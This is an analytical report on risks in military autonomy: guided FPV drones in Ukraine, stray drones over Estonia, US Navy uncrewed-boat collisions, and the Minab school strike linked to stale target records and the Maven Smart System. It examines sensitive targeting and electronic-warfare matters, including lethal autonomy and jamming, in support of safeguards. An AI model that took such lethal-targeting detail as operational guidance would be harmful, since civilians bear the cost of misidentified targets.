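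CSIS summarises the gain as "three to four times", which is lower than most of the range its own figures imply, from three and a half times (20% to 70%) to eight times (10% to 80%). The Fourth Law's own claims are lower. Litnarovych reports a gain of two to five times, and in Euromaidan Press' *One pilot, five bombers* the company's Maksym Savanevskyi claims two to four times for drones with radio control.

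The gain probably also depends on the pilot. According to CSIS, highly skilled FPV pilots succeed 30 to 50% of the time without guidance, so reaching 70 to 80% would multiply their success rate by at most 2.7. Novices have more to gain, and learning the autonomous functions usually takes less than a day. This helps an army short of people, but it also means that less experienced pilots may be choosing the targets.

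A hit here means that the drone reached the selected target, or came within what operators call a "reasonable" radius of it, even if the pilot selected the wrong target. Suppose pilots send 100 drones and select the wrong target five times. At a 15% hit rate, fewer than one of those five mistakes ends in a hit. At 75%, almost four do, because jamming and poor flying had kept drones from hitting some of the people pilots selected by mistake. If the army instead sent only 20 drones at the 75% rate, it would destroy as many targets as before and hit no more wrong ones. So a register should estimate wrong selections per month and include the number of flights, as well as the hit rate.

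### Why developers keep a person in the decision

Ukrainian developers leave the choice of target to a pilot for practical reasons. An interviewee in GZERO Media's *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots* describes cases in which recognition software misidentified a Ukrainian soldier as Russian. Nobody died, but the developers concluded that they could not delegate such decisions to a machine. The interviewee calls this a safety measure more than an ethical one.

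One near miss does not show that software makes this mistake more often than people do. A tired pilot looking at poor analogue video can also mistake a friend for an enemy. But the software's error could recur on every drone that runs the same model, and the soldiers on the ground would have no pilot to call.

Supporters of removing the pilot point first to jamming and the shortage of soldiers. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, founder of The Fourth Law, hopes full autonomy will multiply Ukraine's FPV force "by a factor of 100", according to the Kyiv Independent. The newspaper's *Ukrainian startup says its drones could work on their own* presents the argument that drones with greater autonomy could operate where Russian jamming is heavy and help offset Russia's larger numbers. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that wants Congress to require human involvement in lethal decisions, accepts that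 lost communications are the strongest operational case for autonomy. A machine that needs a link may stop working without one. But the group objects that nobody can recall the weapon in those conditions either, and says both arguments rest on "the same set of facts".

The value of full autonomy to a jammed drone depends largely on when the jamming begins. If the pilot loses contact after choosing a target, terminal guidance can complete the attack and full autonomy adds little. If the jammed area is narrow, cruise control may carry the drone through it. Full autonomy has its clearest advantage when the pilot loses the link before finding a target and is unlikely to regain it. Even then, at least over short distances, an alternative is a drone that trails a fibre-optic cable, which is immune to radio noise but can snag or break. The Institute for the Study of War notes that both armies turned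 to producing more of these drones after difficulties with machine learning on the front line in 2024 and early 2025.

Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes a legal minimum of five seconds for a person to decide before an autonomous lethal engagement, with waivers for commanders and an exemption for urgent defence. This would prevent the fastest rubber-stamping. It would not help if the situation changed in the 36 seconds after the link is cut, so a rule for drones would also need to limit the time between the decision and impact.

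A Ukrainian drone maker may already have tested fully autonomous targeting. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), citing a New Scientist report, describes a one-off test near Bakhmut about two years earlier. The drone maker said that ten quadcopters flew towards the front with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and that they killed two Russian soldiers. A later Small Wars Journal article (2026) attributes the claim to Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a drone developer, and says Kyiv has not confirmed it. Ukraine's rules prohibit fully autonomous targeting at the final stage.

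If the account is accurate, the drones cut their own communications link because the mission's planners had chosen to give up control, not because jamming forced them to. The planners relied on their judgement that only enemy soldiers would be in the area. Such a judgement may be reasonable for a particular stretch of the front at a particular time, but it would not have protected a wounded Russian trying to surrender or a Ukrainian patrol that had lost its way.

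In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, a drone developer for Ukraine's National Guard who goes by "Walrus" said that Ukraine and Russia already had the capability but did not use it widely, and predicted wider use within 18 months.

### Armed drones over the Baltic states and Finland

Ukraine has repeatedly attacked Russian oil ports on the Baltic coast since January 2026, and some of its drones have ended up in neighbouring countries. One hit the chimney of the Auvere power plant in Estonia on 25 March. Another struck a fuel depot in Latvia, according to Baltic News' *Estonia expects Ukraine to improve drone control after airspace breaches*. European Pravda's *Pieces of unidentified drone found in Estonia* (2026) reported that Ukraine's foreign ministry said it had apologised after drones entered Finnish airspace on 29 March.

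By the start of December, 39 Ukrainian drones had entered Estonian airspace on 12 days, and six had fallen on Estonian territory. Daily Baltic's *Ukrainian drones have entered Estonian airspace 39 times* (2026) attributes these figures to the defence minister, Martin Herem. Estonia's armed forces believe the drones they detected at the end of March were heading for Russian military targets near the border, according to Reuters' *Estonia says stray Ukraine drones entered its territory* (2026).

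The evidence that interference diverted the drones is good overall but weaker for any single drone. On 19 May, a Romanian F-16 shot down a drone that had entered Estonia from Russian airspace. The Estonian Defence Forces' *Romanian fighter jet downed a UAV in Estonian airspace* (2026) states that Russia was conducting heavy electronic warfare at the time, including GPS jamming and spoofing. This places the interference and the drone in the same area but does not establish that the interference diverted the drone. In RBC-Ukraine's *Estonia names those responsible for drone incident and refutes Russia’s propaganda* (2026), an Estonian defence ministry adviser said only that earlier drones had "either strayed off course or were diverted".

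Herem's longer list of possible causes includes human or technical errors in setting the route and Russian air defences, which can affect a drone electronically or by hitting it. Herem had no confirmed explanation for a drone that reached Estonia on 11 November through Lithuania and Latvia. That night at least four drones strayed into the Baltic states, NATO scrambled jets, and all three countries briefly told people to seek shelter, according to Sytas and Golubkova (2026), in *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes*.

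Herem also pointed out that Ukraine had sent thousands of drones against targets near Estonia during the period. If "thousands" means 4,000, about 1% entered Estonian airspace. A planner might accept that risk for one drone, but in a raid of 100, the chance that at least one strays is about 63% if the drones go off course independently. They probably don't, because one jammer or badly drawn route can affect several at once. The 39 incursions happened on only 12 days, which fits this pattern. A planner should therefore expect many raids with no strays and a few with several.

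The problem extends beyond Ukraine. OSW, a Polish research centre, reports that Russian drones entered Lithuania twice in July 2025, probably on their way to Ukraine, and that one carried explosives.

Estonia and Ukraine have discussed self-destruction systems and changes to flight paths, according to Euromaidan Press' *Estonia tells Ukraine to control its own drones* (2026). A self-destruct device that relies on satellite navigation could fail because of the same false signals that sent the drone off course. A timer doesn't need those signals, but falling wreckage could still do damage. Moving the route further from the border is simpler and guards against most of the causes on Herem's list, though it may take the drone closer to Russian air defences.

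A neighbouring country may not detect a stray drone in time to intercept it. Estonia's radars detect objects below 100 metres only intermittently. In August 2025, a stray Ukrainian drone entered the country undetected and exploded in the village of Koruste, and a farmer found the wreckage, according to Estonia News' *Experts*. A register that lists "neighbouring air defence will intercept" as a safeguard would need to give the altitude at which interception is likely.

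### The boats off California

On 23 June 2025, a support boat was towing an unmanned boat out of Channel Islands Harbor in California for a Navy exercise. The unmanned boat's engine started, and the boat accelerated past the support boat and capsized it, throwing the captain into the water. Rescuers recovered the captain, who declined medical attention.

The Navy's preliminary investigation found that the unmanned boat had received an "inadvertent command" that turned on its engine, according to DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*. The Navy held an immediate safety stand-down and added safety procedures. It did not answer DefenseScoop's question about whether the command came from a person or a technical fault.

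A second accident followed in July, during a test meant to show off the Pentagon's best autonomous boats. One boat stalled, and while officials tried to fix a software fault, another hit its starboard side, flew over the deck and crashed back into the water. Jeans, reporting for Reuters in August, identified the manufacturers as the American rivals Saronic and BlackSea. BlackSea had also built the boat in the June accident. In The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025), the moving boat approaches at high speed, hits a wave and rides up.

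Jeans attributes both accidents to software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software. This explanation comes from one anonymous person with direct knowledge of the matter. The Navy and both manufacturers declined to comment. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which had acquired technology for the tests, then paused a contract worth almost $20 million with L3Harris, a supplier of autonomy software for some of the boats. The pause suggests that officials doubted the software, but it may have been a precaution. L3Harris said it stood behind its product's safety.

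The reported explanation makes sense given how such boats work. An onboard computer runs the engine and steering. Separate autonomy software, sometimes from another company, sets the boat's course and sends orders to that computer. Each can pass its own tests even if the two fail to communicate. For example, the autonomy software might send "stop" and mark the order as complete, while the onboard computer does not act on it because it requires a different format.

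The stall alone would have been a nuisance. It led to a collision because the second boat failed to avoid a stationary object and nobody stopped it in time. The people working on the stalled boat may have been the ones who would normally have watched the other. A risk list for the test should have included the possibility that one boat fails and takes everyone's attention, with an order for all the others to stop if that happens.

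Official findings on the July collision would help to separate these possibilities, but the Navy's only published finding on either accident is the preliminary one from June. In 2026 GAO, the US Congress's auditor, recommended that the Navy clearly define who is responsible for what in its robotic and autonomous programmes. Its audit covered organisation, not the accidents, but unclear responsibility would make an exchange between two companies' software harder to check.

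Investigators have published more about a civilian collision on Lake Erie between a motor yacht and an uncrewed US government research vessel. *NTSB Calls for New Rules for Uncrewed Vessels After Lake Erie Collision* (Schuler, 2026) reports that they found the research vessel was hard to detect and lacked proper monitoring. Uncrewed vessels therefore need someone watching the data they send, even when the radio link works perfectly.

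### From tests to war

The Navy and the Pentagon have since used both companies' boats against Iran. A Pentagon spokesman told Jeans (2026), in *US deploys uncrewed drone boats in conflict with Iran*, that BlackSea boats had logged more than 450 hours and 2,200 nautical miles on patrol by late March 2026. This is useful evidence of endurance, but patrols averaging about five knots are a poor test of whether boats can avoid each other at high speed. One boat had also become inoperable during another failed test in the Middle East, according to a source briefed on it.

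*Sea drones strike Iranian port in combat first for US* (Barrett, 2026) reports that three Saronic Corsairs struck a submarine and ship maintenance facility at Bandar Abbas in July, the first time the US had used sea drones to attack in combat. The attack shows that the boats can reach a target, but not how many times someone had to intervene on the way.

MarineLink's *Romulus USV Passes Critical Military Test* (2026) relays an announcement by the American shipbuilder HII that two of its small autonomous vessels completed trials that included "degraded-environment testing", and that the Defense Innovation Unit had recognised the project as a success. Such testing could involve jamming, rough seas or both, so a buyer would have to ask what the testers had degraded and by how much. Barrett's *US Navy selects companies for at-sea MUSV prototype testing* (2026) reports that the Navy also chose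 seven companies to compete for a contract for medium-sized unmanned vessels. They began trials at sea that summer, according to CIMSEC's *Prototype Warfare* (2026).

### Telling a jammed link from an internal fault

Jamming usually lowers the signal-to-noise ratio, which the software can detect and use to trigger the drone's lost-link behaviour. An internal fault may leave all radio readings normal. In June 2025 the towed boat received a command that it should not have had, and no lost-link rule would have stopped the engine from starting. The Patriot shootdowns had a similar contrast. One battery was cut off from its headquarters, while another received a false missile track over its link.

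An operator may be unable to tell why a link was lost. In December 2026, Iran's Fars News Agency published a picture of a Corsair on a beach, and the Revolutionary Guards, who have close ties to the agency, claimed to have taken over its controls. The Maritime Executive's *Iran Claims to Have Captured a Saronic Corsair Sea Drone* (2026) calls this unlikely because the boat's communications would be heavily encrypted, and suggests a technical failure or physical capture instead. On an operator's screen, all three might look like a boat that no longer responds. The register entry could sensibly begin with what the operator sees and list the possible causes under it, because the safest first response should not depend on guessing the cause.

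The two kinds of failure also need different tests. Shield AI, an American company, flew its V-BAT drone in Ukraine against seven jammers at once, and the drone passed. A test like that would probably have missed the fault in the towed boat. Engineers can look for an internal fault by keeping the radio link perfect while they delay, drop or repeat messages between the onboard computer and the autonomy software. They can also tie the boat to a dock, with nobody nearby, and send an engine command as if it were being towed.

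How long a system can be allowed to go without contact depends on which link is lost. For the jammed drone, the limit may be 11 seconds in the final approach or several minutes on the way there. Between the autonomy software and the onboard computer inside a boat, even a few seconds can be too long. Suppose the software sends the computer a message every two seconds, and the boat stops after three missed messages. At 35 knots, the Corsair's top speed, the boat covers about 108 metres in those six seconds before it begins to slow down. It would hit a stalled boat 100 metres ahead even though the safeguard worked as designed.

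**What may change meanwhile?** People may move near a drone's target, friendly troops may advance, or a ceasefire may begin. The system's own condition may also change. An engine command that is harmless on open water becomes dangerous once someone has attached a tow rope. A physical switch that disconnects the engine during towing would protect against both mistaken clicks and software faults, so the unit would not have to know which was more likely.

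**Who holds control at each handover?** A drone pilot hands control to the software at lock-on. If the link returns before impact, the pilot needs to know whether the controls work again and whether an abort command will work. During the tow in California, control potentially involved the person sending commands, the autonomy software, the onboard computer and the captain of the support boat. The captain was in the most danger and may have had no way to switch off the engine.

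In their list, Stumborg and colleagues ask whether a system can determine when control has been transferred, but the people beside it need to know too. For each handover, the register should name who gives up control, who takes it, what confirms the change, and what the machine does if no confirmation arrives. A restart needs the same entry. If engineers repair a stalled boat, it may still have its last order in memory, and someone has to cancel that order before the engine starts.

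## The strike on the school in Minab, 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, US missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Human Rights Watch (2026) attributes the damage to highly accurate guided weapons, not to missiles with broken guidance. No communications link seems to have failed, and no order seems to have gone astray. The missiles apparently went where people had sent them, and those people were wrong about what was there.

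### The morning of 28 February

The school shared a walled compound with a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. The Associated Press reconstructed the morning from video, satellite images, rights groups' reports and interviews. Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9.40 a.m. on a school day. Staff in Minab decided to send the children home and called their parents. One father collected his ten-year-old son and offered a lift to two younger relatives, who said their own father was on his way. Ten minutes later he heard the explosions. Several weapons had hit at least five buildings in the compound.

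Sources disagree about the time of the strike. The provincial governor, quoted in Amnesty International's *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026), put it at 10.45 a.m., an hour after US officials say the air campaign began. The Iranian newspaper Etemad Online (2026) puts the first missile at 11.20.

Sources disagree about the number of missiles. *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis published by Just Security, describes three. After the first, the principal reportedly moved pupils into a prayer room, which the second then hit. A UN fact-finding mission counted two cruise missiles, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), and Airwars (2026) says at least two. The sequence matters because someone might have seen the first missile's effect before the next one arrived. Lewis's list of causes from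 past accidents includes civilians who arrive after an initial strike, and parents were coming to this school all morning. *When Intelligence Fails* says investigators should establish whether anyone looked again between missiles or whether the later ones were already on a fixed programme.

| Who gave the figure | People killed | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors at the local hospital that day, according to a resident who spoke to AP | At least 108, probably an undercount | Not given |
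| Iranian state media, in the following days | About 150, then 168 | Not given |
| Etemad Online, April | 156 | Not given |
| Airwars, from names and identities | 157 identified, 168 at most | 123 |
| UN fact-finding mission | 157 | 123 |
| A separate UN communication in July, citing information received | At least 168 | Not given |

The Airwars figure is the most useful minimum because the group identified each person it counted. The 34 adults included 26 staff and five parents. Higher totals, such as the 175 that Crootof gave in April, date from before Airwars published its work. Counts of the children also vary. According to MyJoyOnline, Iranian officials said that 168 people died, around 110 of them children. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives 120 children among 156 dead.

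### What the Pentagon has confirmed

The evidence that an American missile hit the school is strong. Just Security cites video of a Tomahawk missile striking the base next door that day, and pictures of fragments that experts found consistent with a Tomahawk. The United States is the only country in the war known to use Tomahawks. The New York Times reported in March that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States at fault. A US official and a person familiar with the targeting confirmed to The Washington Post (2026) that the inquiry pointed to the US military. The newspaper described an intelligence error on the target list as the probable cause.

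In public, the government has said much less. Four months after the strike, President Trump told reporters, "I don't think it was us." By June the military had said only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on the base, according to Airwars. Admiral Brad Cooper heads Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East. He denied any American role in 38 other cases of damage to Iranian schools and health facilities, Airwars reports, but his denial did not cover Minab.

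A general from outside Central Command submitted a first version of the investigation in April, according to lawmakers cited by KEYT, a local television station, and Central Command then kept it. In June, senators moved to block travel funds for Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's office until Congress received the report, according to AP's *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026). A letter published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026) requested the full text by 20 July, and a second version for the public. Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported in October that officials planned to wait until after the midterm elections on 3 November. O'Connor wrote on 26 November that the Pentagon had still not released its findings. After the Kabul drone strike of 2021, the Pentagon had accepted responsibility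 and explained its mistake in less than a month.

Nearly everything published about the causes therefore comes from anonymous officials. The fullest account is Bloomberg's September 2026 investigation, which cites people involved in the unreleased review. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) and *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) set out the investigation's main findings. People close to a review are well placed to know what it found, but they also choose what to pass on. For example, a targeting officer may prefer to blame bad data, and an intelligence official hasty commanders.

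### What the Maven Smart System does

The Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir, combines detections from Project Maven's recognition software with many other data. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, the system puts satellite images, drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents on a single map. Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024.

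The recognition software draws a yellow box around each possible target it finds. The user selects a target and gets a ranked list of the aircraft or missiles that could hit it. The user can compare how far each has to travel, how long it would take and how much fuel it needs, then order the strike and watch the result on the same screen. According to Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, people used to move this information by hand between eight or nine systems.

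In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using the system matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the Iraq war. CSIS concludes that the software can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but gives no count of wrong targets to support this. An exercise would reveal the danger of out-of-date records only if the organisers had deliberately included some.

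The system also contains a large language model, which until 2026 was Claude, made by the American company Anthropic. Users can ask it questions in ordinary language, or have it summarise documents, look for patterns in thousands of detections and suggest courses of action. An unnamed official credited such models with a fivefold gain in targeting speed, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition. The Pentagon has since fallen out with Anthropic over limits on how the military may use Claude, and another company's model may replace it. Two models can summarise the same file differently, so a risk register should name the model and its version.

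Reports conflict on whether Claude was involved in the strike on the school. The Decoder writes that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. According to New York Times reporting cited in the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran*, this attack did not necessarily use Maven's Claude-powered functions. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* also reports that a chatbot apparently played no decisive part. The accounts that give Claude a smaller role are more plausible, since the military already had the site in its records and did not need a language model to find it. But if a model had summarised those records, it would have repeated the mistake in them.

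The military itself may not know whether AI helped to identify a target. Newswav's *‘We want to use it for everything’* reports that after American strikes in Iraq in February 2024, an official boasted that AI had helped to identify the targets, but Central Command later said it "did not know" whether this was true. A unit's log of who or what first detected each target should therefore also show which software functions ranked the target or summarised its file.

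### From a database to a missile

A lorry on a drone's video can go from detection to attack in minutes. A naval base takes a longer route. According to former military officials interviewed by Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, the base in Minab would have been a "deliberate" target, one that planners select in advance. It would probably have been on a list that the United States had compiled over decades. Just Security, The Decoder and Albergotti between them describe roughly these steps:

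1. The Defense Intelligence Agency records what a site is and gives it a code, for example as part of a military installation.
2. Targeting staff at Central Command turn the record into a proposed target with coordinates. American doctrine requires them to check its current status against all available intelligence instead of accepting the code they inherit.
3. A commander may ask for target vetting, an optional check on the accuracy of the intelligence.
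4. Military lawyers review the target, and planners match it to a weapon and estimate the harm to civilians.
5. The commander approves the target. Reviewers normally look it over again in the last 24 to 48 hours.
6. A ship or aircraft fires, and analysts assess the result.

Several of these checks can depend on the same record. If the record describes a naval building, a lawyer will find a lawful target, and a planner will expect few civilians inside. Just Security makes this point about the legal review, which could not have exposed the error if it started from the old classification. The Patriot battery that shot down Lieutenant White's jet had a similar problem, because its headquarters may only have repeated the false track. A register that lists four reviews as four safeguards should state which reviews use a source that the others do not.

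The law of war also requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is not civilian. Just Security doubts that years-old data can meet this standard for a fixed building visible in commercial satellite images. The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. Just Security thinks a genuine mistake would lack the necessary intent, while the Asser Institute argues that the failure was too obvious for those involved to deny at least accepting the risk. A register could affect such a dispute, because a commander who has signed an entry headed "target records may be out of date" can hardly claim afterwards that the risk was unforeseen.

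### How the record stayed wrong

The building belonged to the base until some time between 2013 and 2016. Satellite images show that the watchtowers were then removed and a fence, three public entrances and a sports field painted on the asphalt were added. The walls were blue and pink. The school also had an online presence for years. AP reports that it was one of more than 30 schools of the same name that served families close to the Revolutionary Guards and other state institutions, although local children attended too. This could have made the mistake harder to notice from patterns of movement, since an officer dropping off a child looks much like an officer arriving for work.

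An American analyst noticed the change in 2019 and recorded it in a digital tool that was not linked to the official target database, according to The Decoder, which cites a Los Angeles Times report. An unnamed US official gave AP a consistent account, saying that one analyst had identified the school as early as seven years before, but that the information was not shared widely enough between agencies and never reached the people who developed targets.

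Senator Tim Kaine's letter to Hegseth (Office of Senator Kaine, 2026) gives a different account of the same events, stating that the analyst's concerns "were not heeded" and that the school "continued to be revalidated" as a target. The two accounts call for different safeguards. If the note never arrived, the military needs to connect its databases. If it arrived and someone set it aside, someone could do the same with the next warning even if the databases were connected, so the military needs a rule that a target comes off the list until a named officer has answered every objection to it in writing.

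Old imagery appears in every account of the strike, but the age of the images does not fully explain the mistake. According to The Decoder, the New York Times reported that the military had used images about seven years old, which would date them to around 2019. According to Erfan's summary, Bloomberg's investigation found that the dividing walls and separate entrances were apparently complete by 2017, and that a 2018 satellite image already showed painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. If these dates are right, even the old images could have shown a school. The reviewers may have had poorer images than Bloomberg did, or they may have only glanced at an image of a building they already believed was military. A register entry for "imagery out of date" should therefore also record who last examined the image without knowing how the database classified the building.

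The database's problems were already known. The military built it in the 1980s, and it still depends heavily on people entering changes by hand. An automated replacement is years behind schedule, and Congress's auditor pointed out deficiencies in 2020. At least two intelligence databases have never been connected to it. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data was 10 or 20 years old. Given these problems and the earlier bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, planners could easily have foreseen that the map might be wrong and included that on a risk list for Iran.

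Stumborg and colleagues raise a time limit for an operator's choice of target, and one would suit database records too. The military could give each entry a date after which it drops out of strike plans unless someone confirms it from a new picture. This would create a lot of work, much of it on sites that have not changed. A hurried clerk could also renew many entries without looking, though the expiry date would at least make the lapse visible.

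Vetting was the next chance to catch the error. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether anyone started the optional vetting process for this one. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, saw no excuse for failing to verify the intelligence. But optional checks tend to be skipped when few people are available to do them. Shanahan also said that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it.

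### The civilian-harm staff

Congress had created an office, the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, to help prevent such mistakes. According to Crootof, the Pentagon as a whole hired about 166 people for this work. According to Bloomberg's sources, Hegseth's cuts left fewer than 20. The team at Central Command shrank from ten people to one, and no specialist in civilian harm looked at the Minab site before the strike.

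The other nine specialists probably would not have had time to save the school on the first day. If each specialist had worked a 12-hour shift and they had divided 1,000 targets between them, ten people would have had about seven minutes for each target, and one person would have had 43 seconds. A civilian-harm team is therefore more useful in the years before a war than on the day it begins.

Wes Bryant, who led the office's assessments of civilian harm, told AP that the cuts stopped its work on updating the no-strike lists, the Pentagon's lists of schools, hospitals, mosques and other protected places. People there knew the lists were out of date. A correct entry for the school would have given planners a second record that contradicted the first. An unnamed former Pentagon official called the bombing a natural result of the staff cuts and of Hegseth's emphasis on lethality. That claim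 is harder to establish because the lists were already unreliable when the cuts came.

### Fourteen minutes per target

The United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS describes as ten times what was possible before the Maven Smart System. A hypothetical staff of 20 reviewers, each working 12 hours, would have about 14 minutes to review each of 1,000 targets, compared with almost two and a half hours each for 100 targets.

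Fourteen minutes could be enough for a reviewer to notice the school if a recent picture were already open beside the old one, but not if the reviewer had to request the picture or also check the coordinates, the weapon and the neighbouring buildings in that time.

Now suppose, again with invented rates, that one record in 200 is out of date, and that reviewers catch 80% of these mistakes when they have plenty of time but 40% when they hurry.

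| | 100 targets in a day | 1,000 targets in a day |
|---|---|---|
| Time per target | 144 minutes | 14 minutes |
| Out-of-date records among the targets | 0.5 | 5 |
| Share that reviewers catch | 80% | 40% |
| Wrong strikes | 0.1 | 3 |

The busy day has 30 times as many wrong strikes because the force works faster and attacks more targets. If it had attacked the same 1,000 targets over ten slower days, it would have made one wrong strike instead of three, so haste triples the number of mistakes. Attacking more targets accounts for the rest of the difference. A commander who wants fewer mistakes can therefore add reviewers, slow down or strike less.

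In practice, reviewers spend more time on some targets than on others. People had worked on parts of the Iranian list for years, and a radar site in the desert needs less attention than a building in a town. But according to Bloomberg's sources, the order for such a large opening attack came only in the last days of February, so staff had far less time to finalise targets than in earlier wars. The first day was also exceptional. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that the White House counted more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, which is about 340 a day, or a third of the first day's rate.

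The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide because they thought a missile was coming at them. In Minab, the attacker chose the date, and the building had been in the same place for more than a decade. A commander might want to hit a naval base in the first hours of a war, before boats and crews disperse. That is a good reason to attack the occupied docks at once, but a weaker reason to attack every building in the compound before someone has looked at a new picture of each.

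Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that the time for review is "exceedingly small" and that leaders have confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. By July, Cooper had reportedly told Washington that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted, but the war continued. If nearly exhausting the list did not end the war, it is hard to argue that delaying strikes on doubtful sites by a few days would have lost it. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September also warned that human approval may not be enough to keep control of AI-enabled decisions. Approval counts as control only if the person approving has time to find a reason to refuse.

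### Could AI have caught the mistake?

Albergotti's sources blame human analysts, who they say missed the changes in the satellite images or failed to add publicly available information to the database. Software could have compared two pictures of the compound or searched the internet for its address, and Reuters found the school in a list of Iranian businesses. On this view, the military used too little AI in the part of the process where it would have helped most.

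The argument is convincing about the task itself. Comparing old and new pictures of thousands of sites is tedious for people and well suited to a machine, and current models can read Persian websites as easily as English ones. Maven's poor record at recognising tanks in snow has little bearing on this, because the school was a fixed site in clear weather and the comparison could have run weeks earlier.

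But Albergotti's own description of the process shows why having the software would not have been enough. Reviewers who noticed an anomaly were supposed to send the target for a closer comparison by computer vision. The tool that might have found the mistake would therefore run only after a person suspected one, and a reviewer with an old picture and a matching record had no anomaly to report. To be a safeguard, the comparison would have to run on every target by default, and someone would have to check the results. If it flagged one target in ten, 100 of the first day's 1,000 would need a person's attention. At an hour each, they would take 100 of the 20 imaginary reviewers' 240 hours, leaving just over nine minutes for each of the other 900.

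### Waiting for a warning

Albergotti wrote in March that the early speculation about AI had "turned out to be wrong". But in September, Bloomberg's sources said that Maven had included the school among the sites it recommended for the first day, and that some staff at Central Command had put too much confidence in its recommendations, according to EconoTimes's summary. Erfan adds that some of these staff reportedly expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, but no warning came.

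This was an error of omission, in Kahn and colleagues' terms, and perhaps worse than the usual kind, because the staff may have relied on a function that Maven did not have. Time pressure made it attractive to assume that Maven had this function, because Maven had reduced work on target lists from hours to minutes, and people used to spend part of those hours arguing over whether each site belonged on the list.

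The accounts are more compatible than the headlines suggest. People created the bad record, and the software then presented it as a recommendation. Just Security warns that such a system could have "laundered" the error into the strike plan by making it look like the product of analysis. An operator's guess aboard the Vincennes became an F-14 label on a display in much the same way.

According to Bloomberg's sources, "some" staff trusted Maven too much, but those staff may not have handled this target. An officer who accepted the recommendation after reading the agency's record would also have been trusting the record at least as much as the software. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. No one seriously disputes this, but it does not show how much that person checked. Erfan's headline, that the Pentagon "blames AI", overstates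 the findings it summarises, in which overreliance on software was one cause alongside old intelligence and staff cuts.

A register could address this with little effort. It should list the checks that each recommendation system does not perform, in words a tired officer can understand, such as "Maven has not checked whether this record is current."

### A flawed institution

Crootof thinks the main problem is how the Pentagon chooses targets, and that the argument about AI misses this. In Crootof's view, AI speeds up whatever process it is added to. The Pentagon had studied more than 2,000 incidents and knew that misidentification caused half of the cases of civilian harm in Afghanistan. It had a plan from 2022, staff to carry it out and instructions to use AI to reduce the danger, but it then scrapped the policies and eliminated the posts. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural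 Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) similarly argues that such systems amplify existing failures and make them part of the institution.

The evidence from special operations strengthens Crootof's case. As the rate of civilian harm fell, the rate of successful missions rose. NPR (2026) reported that Hegseth had complained of "stupid rules of engagement" at the start of the war, which suggests that he saw a trade-off between protecting civilians and fighting well. Better intelligence could have improved both rates without either causing the other, but the figures don't support the idea that protecting civilians makes missions less successful.

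The dates complicate the part of the argument that blames the cuts. The record was probably wrong by 2016, and it was not corrected after an analyst's note in 2019 or during about two years in which the civilian-harm programme was growing. A flawed institution explains the strike well, but the institution was flawed under several administrations. The cuts did, however, remove people who were working on one of the few lists that might have contradicted the database, shortly before the military used Maven to help it attack more targets in a day than ever before.

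Lewis, whose study of past incidents shaped much of the Pentagon's earlier thinking, told O'Connor that civilian deaths often came from "false assumptions that go unchallenged", and that AI which copies existing tasks can speed up this kind of error. Lewis thinks that whether anyone checks a decision afterwards matters more than whether a person or a machine made it. A check made after a strike cannot save the school that was hit, but it could protect the next one. Keeping the report secret is therefore a hazard, because other commands use similar records and the same software, and their planners need to know which step failed.

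### Palantir's denial and its later changes

Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Its point about the data is fair, because the Defense Intelligence Agency keeps the records and a company that makes map software can't inspect a site in Minab.

After the strike, the company added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target, look for reasons to disqualify it, and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers have missed. Erfan treats this as a sign that the company was fixing the gap that led to the strike. The change shows that such a check was feasible within months, but a repair after an accident does not prove that the earlier design was defective, and customers would be worse off if companies avoided improvements for fear of seeming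 guilty. Lewis explains the check's earlier absence by arguing that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, and so don't get them. A risk register can list both the buyer's failure to ask and the supplier's failure to offer, and assign them to different owners.

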